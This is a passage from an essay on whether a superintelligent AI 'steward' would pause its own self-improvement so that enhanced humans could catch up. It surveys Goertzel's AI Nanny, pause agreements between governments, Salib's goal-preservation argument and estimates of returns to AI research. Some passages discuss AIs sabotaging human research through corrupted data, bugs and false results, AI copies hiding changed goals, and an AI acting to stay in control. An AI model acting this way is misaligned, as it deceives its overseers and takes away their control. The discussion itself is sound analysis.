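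A pause also needs a way to check that the AI has not changed while people were catching up. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers give an outside auditor a hash of each new model, a short fingerprint computed from the exact numbers that make it up. Companies could then use the model only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. A steward could file its own fingerprint on the first day of a pause, and auditors could compare it with a new one later. A match would show that the system they examined was unchanged, but it would not rule out an improved copy on a computer they didn't know about.

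Cortese's scheme requires each new version of the AI to still want to wait for humans, so at least that goal has to survive repeated self-modification. Yet he presented the scheme as a way around the problem of building an AI whose goals survive such changes. He also thought it unethical to confine a self-modifying mind to goals that someone else had chosen, and a duty to wait for humans looks very much like such a goal.

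### A nanny that doesn't grow

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the computer scientist Ben Goertzel proposed an AI guardian that would avoid most self-modification. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would control a large force of robots and watch the world through a global surveillance system. Its built-in goals would forbid it to raise its own intelligence quickly and require it to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Meanwhile it would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose, and prevent technologies that might stop it from doing its job.

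Goertzel wanted the Nanny to give people time to work out how to create a far more powerful AI that would be good for them. The 200-year term was arbitrary. If people found the answer after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thought tolerable because the Nanny would keep them alive and comfortable. If they still had no answer at the end, they could start the Nanny again. An academic version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent the transition forever. Chalmers had suggested that if nobody builds superintelligence in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or human-level AIs decide not to, and the paper presents a permanent Nanny as one way this could happen.

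A pause for understanding need not last until humans match the AI. The Nanny could hand over control to a trustworthy superintelligence while humans were no cleverer than before, and Goertzel would count that as a success. He hopes that some copies of himself will gradually merge with very powerful AIs while others stay much as he is, but that would happen after the 200 years are up.

Enhancing people earlier might even undermine the Nanny. Suppose it stays at 10 and humans double every ten years. They pass it after 33 years, and by the time it hands over they are about a hundred thousand times as able as it is. Some people feared that someone might secretly build something smarter than the Nanny. Goertzel answered that the Nanny would be much cleverer than the people it supervised, like a person watching over chimpanzees. That answer would fail after a few decades of human enhancement. To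 keep doing its job, the Nanny might have to treat enhancement as one of the technologies it must prevent.

People also disagree about whether anyone could build a safe Nanny. An entry on the online forum LessWrong includes an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who thought that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a superintelligence safe. Goertzel thought the Nanny would be much easier, because its designers would not need its goals to survive radical self-modification. But he admitted that its goals would be hard to specify exactly and that people might not be able to correct a mistake once it was in charge. He offered no remedy for a fatal flaw discovered shortly after the launch.

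### Pausing before there is a steward

Humans could also pause AI while they still controlled it. In the scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race and then let other countries and companies catch up. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote when announcing the scenario that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They say they are recommending this plan, not predicting it, and put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

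The purpose is again to gain time for safety research and to keep power from falling into a few hands. But an early pause would also help with parity, because humans would have much less catching up to do. If they stopped the AI when it had twice the ability of an unenhanced human, they would need one doubling to match it. That would take ten years at their own pace, compared with 33 years if a steward stops on the day of its offer.

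During an early pause, nobody would have a superintelligence to help with human enhancement. *AI 2040* describes a great many AIs that are as good as the best human experts, but enhancement would still depend on slow trials and on children growing up. A baby born after embryo selection in 2029 would be about eleven in 2040. The scenario allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved the safety problems, so people could in principle extend it for enhancement too. They would then need to keep rival governments to the agreement for several decades.

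Kokotajlo thinks agreements of this kind may break down, and the plan tries to limit the damage if they do. If countries kept building computers during a pause and then started racing again, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. AI would then improve faster than if they had never paused. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which data centres built after the deal could be destroyed if the deal collapses.

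A steward's pause could end just as suddenly. If the steward built new computers throughout a 23-year wait, it could use them all on the first day after the pause and undo much of what people had gained. To prevent this, the pause would have to cover hardware as well as software, or the steward would have to share the new computers with enhanced humans.

Governments can also check on each other in ways that people could not check on a steward. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare and inspect, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan. Each side could threaten to destroy the other's new data centres if the other cheated. People could not threaten a steward this way, so its pause would last as long as it chose.

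## Would an AI in charge have reason to hold itself back?

Nobody could force an AI in charge to pause its self-improvement, so it would need its own reason to do so. But most writers on AI risk expect an AI that can improve itself to keep doing so, because being smarter would usually help it get more of whatever it wants.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes this part of a more general claim that agents with very different goals will all seek things such as resources and survival, because these are useful for almost any final goal. He includes greater intelligence because better reasoning leads to better decisions. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also says that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will".

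Bostrom allows that some agents have less reason to become more intelligent. They may have reliable expert advice, or prefer to use the time and storage that thinking takes for something else. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. But Bostrom expects an AI to value intelligence very highly if its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the future as it liked. An AI in charge already has that power, so although it may still want to become more intelligent, it has less reason to hurry.

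*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, challenges the presumption, arguing that if an agent's desires were chosen at random, we should not give better than even odds that it would choose to enhance its own mind. But a steward's desires would not be random, since people or earlier AIs would have trained it to want particular things. Looking after humanity indefinitely is an open-ended goal, and extra intelligence would probably help with it.

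### The AI's own alignment problem

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts that intelligence is useful but argues that getting more of it is dangerous for the AI. A law professor at the University of Houston, he starts from the usual reasons for humans to fear an AI cleverer than themselves and applies them to an AI that is thinking about improving itself:

1. Ability and goals can vary independently, so an improved AI may not share the original's goals.
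2. Whatever the improved AI wants, it will probably seek resources and try to survive, and it will be better at both than the original.
3. Making sure that the improved AI keeps the original's goals is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. An AI that understands this, and has not solved the problem, therefore has good reason not to improve itself.

The third step is the least obvious, because an AI might seem able to copy its goal into its successor. Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips. If it builds a smarter AI that gets credit only for its own clips, the two will compete for metal. If both get credit for the same clips, their values may still differ. The first AI learned to make clips by bending wire and may have come to value bending for its own sake. Its successor finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paper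 clips, but an AI that cares about bending would regard the change as a disaster.

Researchers have seen something similar in a simple game. They trained an AI to open locked chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. They then tested it with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys at least as much as the chests they opened.

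To pass on its actual goals, an AI would have to find them among the billions of numbers that make it up. Commenters on the online version of Salib's paper suggested that it could avoid this by changing itself a little at a time and keeping a backup. Salib replied that an AI that modifies itself faces the same danger as one that builds a successor. Once its goals had changed, it would want to keep the new ones, so it wouldn't restore the backup. It might be able to stop just before its goals changed, but probably only if it could already read them.

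That reply works less well if the AI leaves itself unchanged and experiments on copies. One commenter proposed that the AI delete each copy after its task, before the copy's goals could drift far. The original would stay in charge and could reject any change it disliked, but it would first have to detect the change. A copy much cleverer than the original might hide its new goals until the original had adopted them.

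### Which improvements are safe?

Some improvements may not change an AI's goals. Commenters suggested faster processors, more accurate knowledge of the world, and narrow AIs that would serve the main one "as fingers". Salib agreed that his argument concerns only improvements that might change goals in unplanned ways. But he expected the safer improvements to be less transformative, and he doubted that even extra speed was always safe. A human mind running at enormous speed would find physical objects painfully slow to deal with and might come to prefer quite different work.

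Salib's concession matters for anyone trying to catch up, because an AI that refused every risky redesign could still double its speed each year and be about a thousand times as fast after a decade. People with biological brains would fall behind, but uploads could keep up with this kind of growth if the steward let them use the same new computers, since faster hardware would speed up both kinds of mind.

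Simple goals may also be easier for an AI to preserve. Checking that a successor's goal is still to make as many paper clips as possible seems easier than checking that its goal is still to make human lives go well. If so, the danger Salib describes would hold back well-meaning AIs more than AIs with simple goals. Salib gives some reason to doubt that simple goals are easier to preserve, since training can scatter even a simple goal across billions of numbers. But an AI with a simple goal might be able to write it into a completely new design.

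*Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?*, an online discussion, raises the same question as Salib ("foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion). One commenter argues that an AI would find alignment easier than people do, because it could examine itself closely and would be making something similar to itself. The commenter adds that an AI might accept some risk to its goals anyway, because a successor that shared only the most important ones might achieve more than an original that never improved.

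Whether an AI should risk building a successor depends on how much it expects to achieve without one. Suppose a successor would achieve everything the AI wants if it kept the AI's goals, and nothing if it didn't. An AI that expects to achieve only 5 per cent of what it wants, perhaps because people are about to replace it, should accept even a one-in-ten chance that its successor keeps its goals. An AI in charge that already expects to achieve 90 per cent should build a successor only if that chance is better than nine in ten.

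Small risks would also add up. If each doubling had a 1 per cent chance of changing a steward's goals, a steward that doubled every year for a century would have only a 37 per cent chance of keeping them throughout. A steward that cared about humanity would have to count losing its goals as a risk to humanity too.

Salib considers three abilities: improving AI, understanding the danger, and solving the problem of goals. An AI's behaviour depends on the order it acquires them in. He thinks understanding the danger will come first, since most people can follow the argument but few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved the problem of goals. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time around the human level, at least if the AIs get to decide.

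AI progress hasn't levelled off so far. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, but people ordered it. Because people have directed this progress, it is weak evidence of what an AI would choose for itself.

Salib's reason for restraint no longer applies once an AI can preserve its goals, good or bad, as it improves itself. He expects superhuman AIs to solve this problem before humans do. A steward has probably improved itself many times already, so it either has a solution or has been willing to risk its goals. His argument therefore fits an AI near the human level better than it fits a steward, unless each new level of ability makes the problem hard again.

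### Could AIs enforce a pause on everyone?

An AI that held back would gain little if people went on to build something cleverer. Salib thinks that the first few AIs able to improve themselves might cooperate to prevent this. To cooperate, they could show one another their code or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. They might then sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. Like humans, they would have reason to fear a cleverer AI, but they would also risk being switched off, because developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

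*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar pause. In its scenario, the first AIs able to develop technology without human help are somewhat saner than people and take the dangers of superintelligence more seriously. Companies keep building smarter ones, and society gives them more control. Eventually the most influential AIs are strong enough to stop further development until somebody knows how to continue safely. Superintelligence might then arrive decades after it became possible. The scenario fails if the AIs find the safety problem easy, or if a reckless company builds a superintelligence before they can stop it.

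A commenter on the essay thought such a pause unlikely because it would require AIs to prefer their current values to the better ones a smarter mind might hold, and the commenter saw no reason to expect this. The commenter thought any such AI "worth the name" would be "accelerationist", meaning it would want faster progress.

Bostrom's paper argues that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals, even if it has no sense of self and no fear of death, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in future. But he also allows that an agent may want to acquire different goals, much as a selfish person might want to become compassionate. AIs that wanted whatever a wiser mind would want might well speed up self-improvement. So might AIs that valued progress itself, which another reply in *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* describes as quite natural. Which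 of these AIs people get would depend on how developers train them.

Even if such a pause happened, it might not help people catch up. Enhanced humans would also be growing more capable, and the AIs can't control their goals. If the AIs paused because they feared cleverer minds, they would have the same reason to stop people from becoming cleverer. Both sides could then stop improving, which would leave the gap as it was.

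### What would a benevolent steward lose by waiting?

If a benevolent steward shared Chalmers's preference for a world in which humans are the machines' peers, it would value that parity for its own sake. That might give it a reason to hold back that Salib's paper clip maker doesn't have. It would have to weigh this reason against the possible downsides of pausing.

The most obvious risk of holding back is that a rival might overtake the AI. Suppose rivals had a 2 per cent chance each year of overtaking a steward that had stopped improving. In the shared example, humans need 33 years to catch a steward that stops at once, and it would have about an even chance of losing control in that time. If it grows for ten years first, they need 123 years, and the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

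An AI with no rivals would not face this disadvantage. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a superintelligence that faces no serious rivals or opposition and can therefore decide global policy alone. A steward would be in this position. Bostrom lists several reasons a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped, and two of them fit a pause. The singleton might have a final value that requires it to abstain, or it might have made a binding promise. He adds that unwanted arms races would not give it a reason to develop technology.

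Goertzel makes a similar point about his AI Nanny. Critics cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this argument applies mainly to AIs competing with others of roughly equal strength. The Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone built one in secret or it met aliens.

Bostrom disagrees with part of this. He argues that a superintelligence without rivals would still want more resources, because it could use them to build better defences and make better plans. A steward without rivals could therefore pause more safely, but it would still have uses for more intelligence.

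The monopoly might not last either. Like Goertzel's Nanny, a steward that paused its own improvement would find it harder to supervise people as they approached its level. If it only wanted to stay in charge, it would have good reason to resume improving itself just before humans caught up.

### Dangers, cures and galaxies

A steward that stops improving might miss a danger that a cleverer one would notice. For instance, it might approve a physics experiment without understanding what could go wrong. But improvement is dangerous too if it can change the steward's goals. Suppose a paused steward has a 5 per cent chance per century of missing a catastrophe. A steward that doubles its ability every year would avoid that risk, but if each doubling has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of corruption within the century is 63 per cent. On these numbers, the paused steward would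 be much safer for humanity. If the steward had fully solved the problem of keeping its goals intact, continuing to improve would be safer.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that nearly all threats to humanity's existence over the next thousand years come from people. A world that can stop everyone from building superintelligence can probably also stop them from making weapons that could end humanity. The essay is about a pause by governments, but its argument applies even more strongly to a steward, which would have far more power to enforce a pause.

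A pause also delays everything that only a more intelligent AI could provide. How much this matters depends on what the steward can already do. Goertzel, who wanted even a mildly superhuman Nanny to help end disease, treated its slower growth as a temporary drawback. If a steward could already cure nineteen out of twenty diseases, its pause would delay only the last cure, though that delay would still matter to people with that disease.

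People who think mainly about the distant future may see little harm in waiting. About 4 billion galaxies are within reach by the essay's estimate, and a commenter estimates that the expansion of the universe takes one out of reach every few years. A pause of a thousand years would then mean losing a few hundred galaxies, less than a millionth of the total.

People alive at the time could die during the delay. The essay suggests cryonics, in which companies freeze the dead in the hope that later technology can restore them. It takes the low demand for cryonics as a sign that few people take this objection to waiting seriously. A commenter gave another reason for refusing cryonics, that a restored brain might belong to someone very similar who did not continue the original person's experience. A steward could probably freeze people much better than today's companies can, but it couldn't simply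 overrule people who had that doubt.

So the people who would gain most from a pause may not be the ones harmed by it. A healthy young person who hopes to become the steward's equal might gladly wait 33 years, while an old person with an incurable disease might not. A benevolent steward might ask people what they wanted, and would then have to decide how much weight to give a dying minority.

### Would a self-limiting steward be safe?

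If Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection to Goertzel's Nanny AI is right, an AI in charge that could reliably hold itself back would already be almost safe enough that it didn't need to. It would have to understand what people want, interpret its limits correctly, and keep to them even when it had the power to break them. A pause would therefore not be an easy substitute for getting the AI's goals right.

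Salib treats preserving an AI's goals as it improves as a hard problem in its own right, which supports Goertzel's reply that a guardian is easier to make safe if it doesn't radically modify itself. But a guardian could change its mind about its goals without becoming any smarter. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* warns that an AI might reflect on its humane goals and decide it would rather have others. It would correct whatever it regarded as a flaw, which might include its wish to wait for humans.

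The objection also changes the main reason for a pause. If people could almost trust the steward with further growth, safety would be a weaker reason for it to pause, and its main reason would be that people wanted to catch up.

### When the gap is a choice

An adult stays ahead of a toddler on a walk because they have longer legs and choose not to stop. The humans in the shared example fall further behind every year because of the two growth rates, one of which the steward controls. If the steward can stop without serious loss and never does, its decision makes the gap permanent.

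The decision could still be a good one. People might have voted for faster cures, or might not care about being the steward's equals. Some of the gap might be beyond the steward's control, because a pause can't remove the limits of a biological brain. A steward with dangerous rivals might also have no acceptable way to stop growing. But if a steward controls its own growth and faces no rivals, the fact that AIs improve faster than people doesn't fully explain a lasting gap.

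If the AI declines to pause, people can infer that it values something more than letting them catch up, or that it doubts a pause would work. They can't tell from the refusal alone which is true. It might want to save lives, it might have seen a danger they can't understand, or it might not care whether they ever become its equals.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a steward is equally likely to be well-meaning or indifferent. Suppose also that a well-meaning steward would refuse to pause in six cases out of ten, because pausing would delay cures, and an indifferent one in nine out of ten. A refusal should then lower the probability that the steward means well from 50 per cent to 40. If people had already accepted the delay in a fair vote, a well-meaning steward might refuse in only two cases out of ten. If the indifferent one still refused in nine, a refusal should lower the probability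 to about 18 per cent.

People could also examine the reasons the AI gives for not pausing. If it says it needs to stay ahead of rivals, it should be able to say who they are, since it is supposed to have none. If it says a pause would delay cures, people can check whether it uses its new abilities for medicine. They can also ask for something less than a pause, such as a larger share of its computers for uploads, which it would need a different reason to refuse.

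Agreeing to pause wouldn't prove that the AI meant well either, because it might be protecting its own goals from change. People could learn more from what it did during the pause. An AI that was waiting for people to catch up would keep enhancing them and would not resume improving itself until they had. One that was only protecting itself might neglect or forbid enhancement, and it would resume as soon as it knew how to improve itself safely, even if people were still far behind.

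## Do the returns to intelligence run out?

A steward's growth might slow or stop even if it never chose to hold back, because further gains in intelligence might become too hard to find or run out. People could then close the gap without anyone agreeing to a pause.

Discussions of this possibility often run three claims together:

- Each gain in intelligence is harder to find than the last.
- Intelligence has an upper limit.
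- Beyond some point, extra intelligence stops being useful.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Intelligence could keep getting harder to increase without ever reaching a limit. It could also stop being useful while still being easy to increase. A perfect player of noughts and crosses, for example, gains nothing at that game by becoming cleverer. The claims also have different consequences for people trying to catch up. If gains only get harder to find, the AI slows down but may never stop, whereas an upper limit would stop it. If extra intelligence stops being useful, the AI can keep pulling ahead, but its lead matters less and less.

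### Does one gain pay for the next?

Chalmers rests his argument for superintelligence on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is true, an AI that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. If that means a hundred times the human level, 49 generations of 10 per cent gains are enough.

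Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to runaway self-improvement. In his example, a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. An AI that improved this way would never get more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

Shrinking gains don't always produce an upper limit, though. Suppose the gains are 10 per cent, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, with the hundredth at 0.1 per cent. After two generations, this AI would look exactly like the one in Chalmers's example, but it will eventually pass any level. It needs about 620 generations to double its ability and about six billion to multiply it by ten, so the lack of a ceiling would make no practical difference to anyone waiting for it to become ten times as able.

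Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that Alan Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. Chalmers also argues that even if intelligence rose only a little, a large increase in speed would produce some of the same effects.

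Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much thinking an AI gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. He compares this return to the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, which is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, until the factor passed one. The factor reached only 1.0006, but the count then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold.

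Yudkowsky expects a "fizzle" if the return on an AI's thinking is well below one, a gradual speed-up of the world economy if it is slightly above one, and an intelligence explosion if it is much higher. The return could be low because many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If the gain is the logarithm of the work, an AI that does a million units of thinking gains six. Adding those six to the next round would raise the gain to only about 6.000003.

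Yudkowsky favours the view that returns are high, partly because human evolution didn't need ten times as long for each further step in brainpower. He calls his own short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also notes that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. Enhancement would change that, so high returns could help humans as well as the AI.

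### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence. His five arguments concern whether growth could then stay fast while intelligence rose by many orders of magnitude.

He first argues that sustained exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. One reply is that a permanent gap requires much less than an explosion, since steady exponential growth can be enough. Effective compute has already grown about tenfold a year for a decade. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, according to Genewein and colleagues. Given the past decade, a few more years of fast growth is a fairly ordinary claim, but the trend is weak evidence about the next century.

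Forecasters also treat an explosion as possible rather than likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report a 2025 exercise in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8 per cent.

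Thorstad's second argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish get caught first. After adjusting for inflation, each billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of computer chip researchers fell eighteenfold, so keeping chips improving at their usual pace took far more effort. AI research has also used up some easy gains, since each discovery can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

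But AI can add researchers far faster than a university can. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing power grew tenfold a year, there would be enough for eighteen times as many AI researchers in little more than a year. How long the next discovery takes also depends on who is looking for it, although Thorstad is right that the difficulty lies in the problem and that changing the researcher can't remove it. By 2026, AI systems had produced results on two problems that people had already been working on. They had constructed a finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and had produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers.

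His third argument is about bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, a process can become at most ten times as fast if a tenth of it can't be sped up. The best reply is that the part that can't be sped up may shrink as AI takes over tasks that once needed people, such as choosing what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

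Experiments may be a harder bottleneck to remove. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If testing better ideas still requires large experiments, cleverer researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computers. Attempts to measure how far researchers can substitute for experiments have been inconclusive.

Thorstad then turns to physics. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce a great deal of heat, and the factories that make them cost billions. So far, investment and better algorithms have added more to effective compute than better chips have. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. But investment can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, and data centres also face local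 opposition, which stopped at least twenty American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. It has grown exponentially in recent years. Ord warns against reading too much into this, because an AI that did one kind of office task with perfect reliability would have an infinite time horizon, even if it lacked creativity or needed far more examples than a person to learn anything new.

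The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, fits Thorstad's pattern better. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, so exponential growth in compute raises the score linearly. As with chess ratings, though, rescaling the index could make the same progress look exponential.

Thorstad makes a good case against an endless intelligence explosion. He gives less reason to think the AI will slow down before it is far beyond people. The difficulty of finding new ideas would also hinder anyone trying to improve a human brain.

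### Putting numbers on research

Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. Thorstad examined Bostrom's reasons for expecting the difficulty to stay low, such as the gains from giving an AI a larger library to learn from, and found most of them plausible but modest. Economists have tried to estimate both the effort and the difficulty.

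They start from a standard equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much AI thinking a given computer can do. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 0.4, twice as many researchers make progress only 32 per cent faster, because some of them hinder each other or discover the same things. The exponent β captures the growing difficulty of new ideas. If β is 0.32 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency lowers the percentage growth rate by about 20 per cent.

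Once AIs do the research, the number of researchers depends on how many AIs the computers can run. If *C* is the stock of computers, *L* is *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency now supplies twice as many researchers, which raises the growth rate by 32 per cent, but it also uses up easy ideas, which lowers the rate by 20 per cent. The net effect is a rise of about 6 per cent, so each doubling comes slightly sooner than the last. With computers held fixed, growth explodes only if the first effect outweighs the second (λ exceeds β) and research loops can keep getting shorter.

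Ord points out that this is an explosion in the amount of thinking, since *A* measures how many AIs a computer can run, not how clever they are. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Running more copies of a steward wouldn't make any one copy harder for a person to match.

Economists often report the ratio λ/β, the return to research, because it is easier to estimate than either exponent. It measures how many doublings of efficiency have accompanied each doubling of research effort, and an explosion requires it to exceed one. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, takes a return of about 1.25 from a 2024 study of software such as computer vision and chess programs. With λ at 0.4, that gives the β of 0.32 used above. But the model allows β to vary by a factor of about ten. A β range of 0.1 to 1, for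 example, would give returns from 4 down to 0.4. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that returns may be high enough for explosive growth but that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling every year. They also list several other estimates of how fast efficiency is growing, and the table shows the return each would imply if research effort still tripled. The last column assumes that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers and that λ is 0.4. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

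| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 1.61 times as long as the last |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.06 times as long |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | the same time |
| Whole training process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.97 times as long |
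| Whole training process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.87 times as long |

Published estimates therefore range from a marked slowdown to an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives reasons to distrust all of them. They measure the cost of training models but ignore the cost of running them. They also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some apparent progress in software may have come from bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, gives large gains when training compute is high but much smaller ones when it is low.

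The outcome also depends on whether AIs can do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two ways better AI can help: it gets more out of the available computers, and it takes over tasks that only people could do before. The slower of the two limits progress. If each doubling of efficiency doubles the available thinking but human-only tasks hold the gain in research capacity to 41 per cent, the condition for an explosion becomes λ × 0.5 > β. The values from *GATE* would then fail this condition, because λ × 0.5 is 0.2 and β is 0.32.

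### What compute and cost add

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research improves the algorithms. If each improvement in the algorithms leads to a larger one through this loop, progress keeps speeding up without extra people or computers.

On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The loop would sustain itself only if each point raised research productivity by about 15 per cent, so that 4.5 points roughly doubled it.

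The actual gain seems to be about 9 per cent per point, so doubling efficiency raises research productivity by only about half. This estimate spreads the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers over the 16 points of progress since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could still become self-sustaining soon.

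Their conclusion depends on which row of the previous table is right. If the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimated return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

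Better algorithms may also be of little use without bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which making an AI's algorithms more efficient helps only until their efficiency matches the AI's training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 would make the AI ten times as capable, but raising it further would do nothing until the AI got more compute. Progress would then come in spurts, each ending when the AI needed more hardware.

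A company has to pay for that hardware. More capable AI can earn the money, which creates a second feedback loop through the economy, but this loop is slower because building power stations and factories takes time. If the cost of each advance grew faster than the economy, research would eventually run out of money. A steward wouldn't need to persuade investors, but it would still need energy, materials and time to build.

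### How high are the ceilings?

Ord lists six limits at which an AI's intelligence might level off. He doesn't say how high they are, so the last column of the table is only a rough judgement.

| Limit | Why it might stop growth | How far above present humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs evidence and can't predict everything | Probably very far |
| Resources | The solar system has one star, and reaching others is slow | Enormously far |
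| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows | Already far above in speed |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Far above in some subjects, unknown in others |
| Training data | Much human skill and local knowledge never gets written down | Perhaps close, for some skills |
| The first AI's design | Its own flaws might keep it from going further | Anywhere |

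A steward is superintelligent by definition, so no limit near the human level can have stopped it. The upper rows matter most for people living under a steward.

Physics sets some of the highest limits. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, a machine running at this minimum on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, or 700,000 times de Garis's figure for the brain's operations. An operation may involve many bits, so the real advantage would be smaller. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10^25 times the power of a brain. Together, these two factors allow roughly a hundred doublings in processing, which an AI that doubled every year would use up in about a century.

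After that it would have to spread to other stars. If it expanded at a steady speed through evenly spaced stars, its resources would grow with the cube of time. After a thousand years of expansion, the next doubling would take another 260 years, and each later doubling would take longer. These limits apply to processing, and nobody knows how much intelligence more processing would add.

Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical upper limit on intelligence, an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every explanation of its experience that a computer could represent and gives simpler ones more weight. No agent would do better on average over all the worlds that a computer could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI, and simple approximations need rapidly growing resources for each small improvement. An AI could therefore keep getting closer to this limit as long as it could find more computers.

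Human intelligence is unlikely to be near the upper limit. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit. Evolution might have reached a local peak, where every small change makes a mind worse, but a designer can jump to a quite different design.

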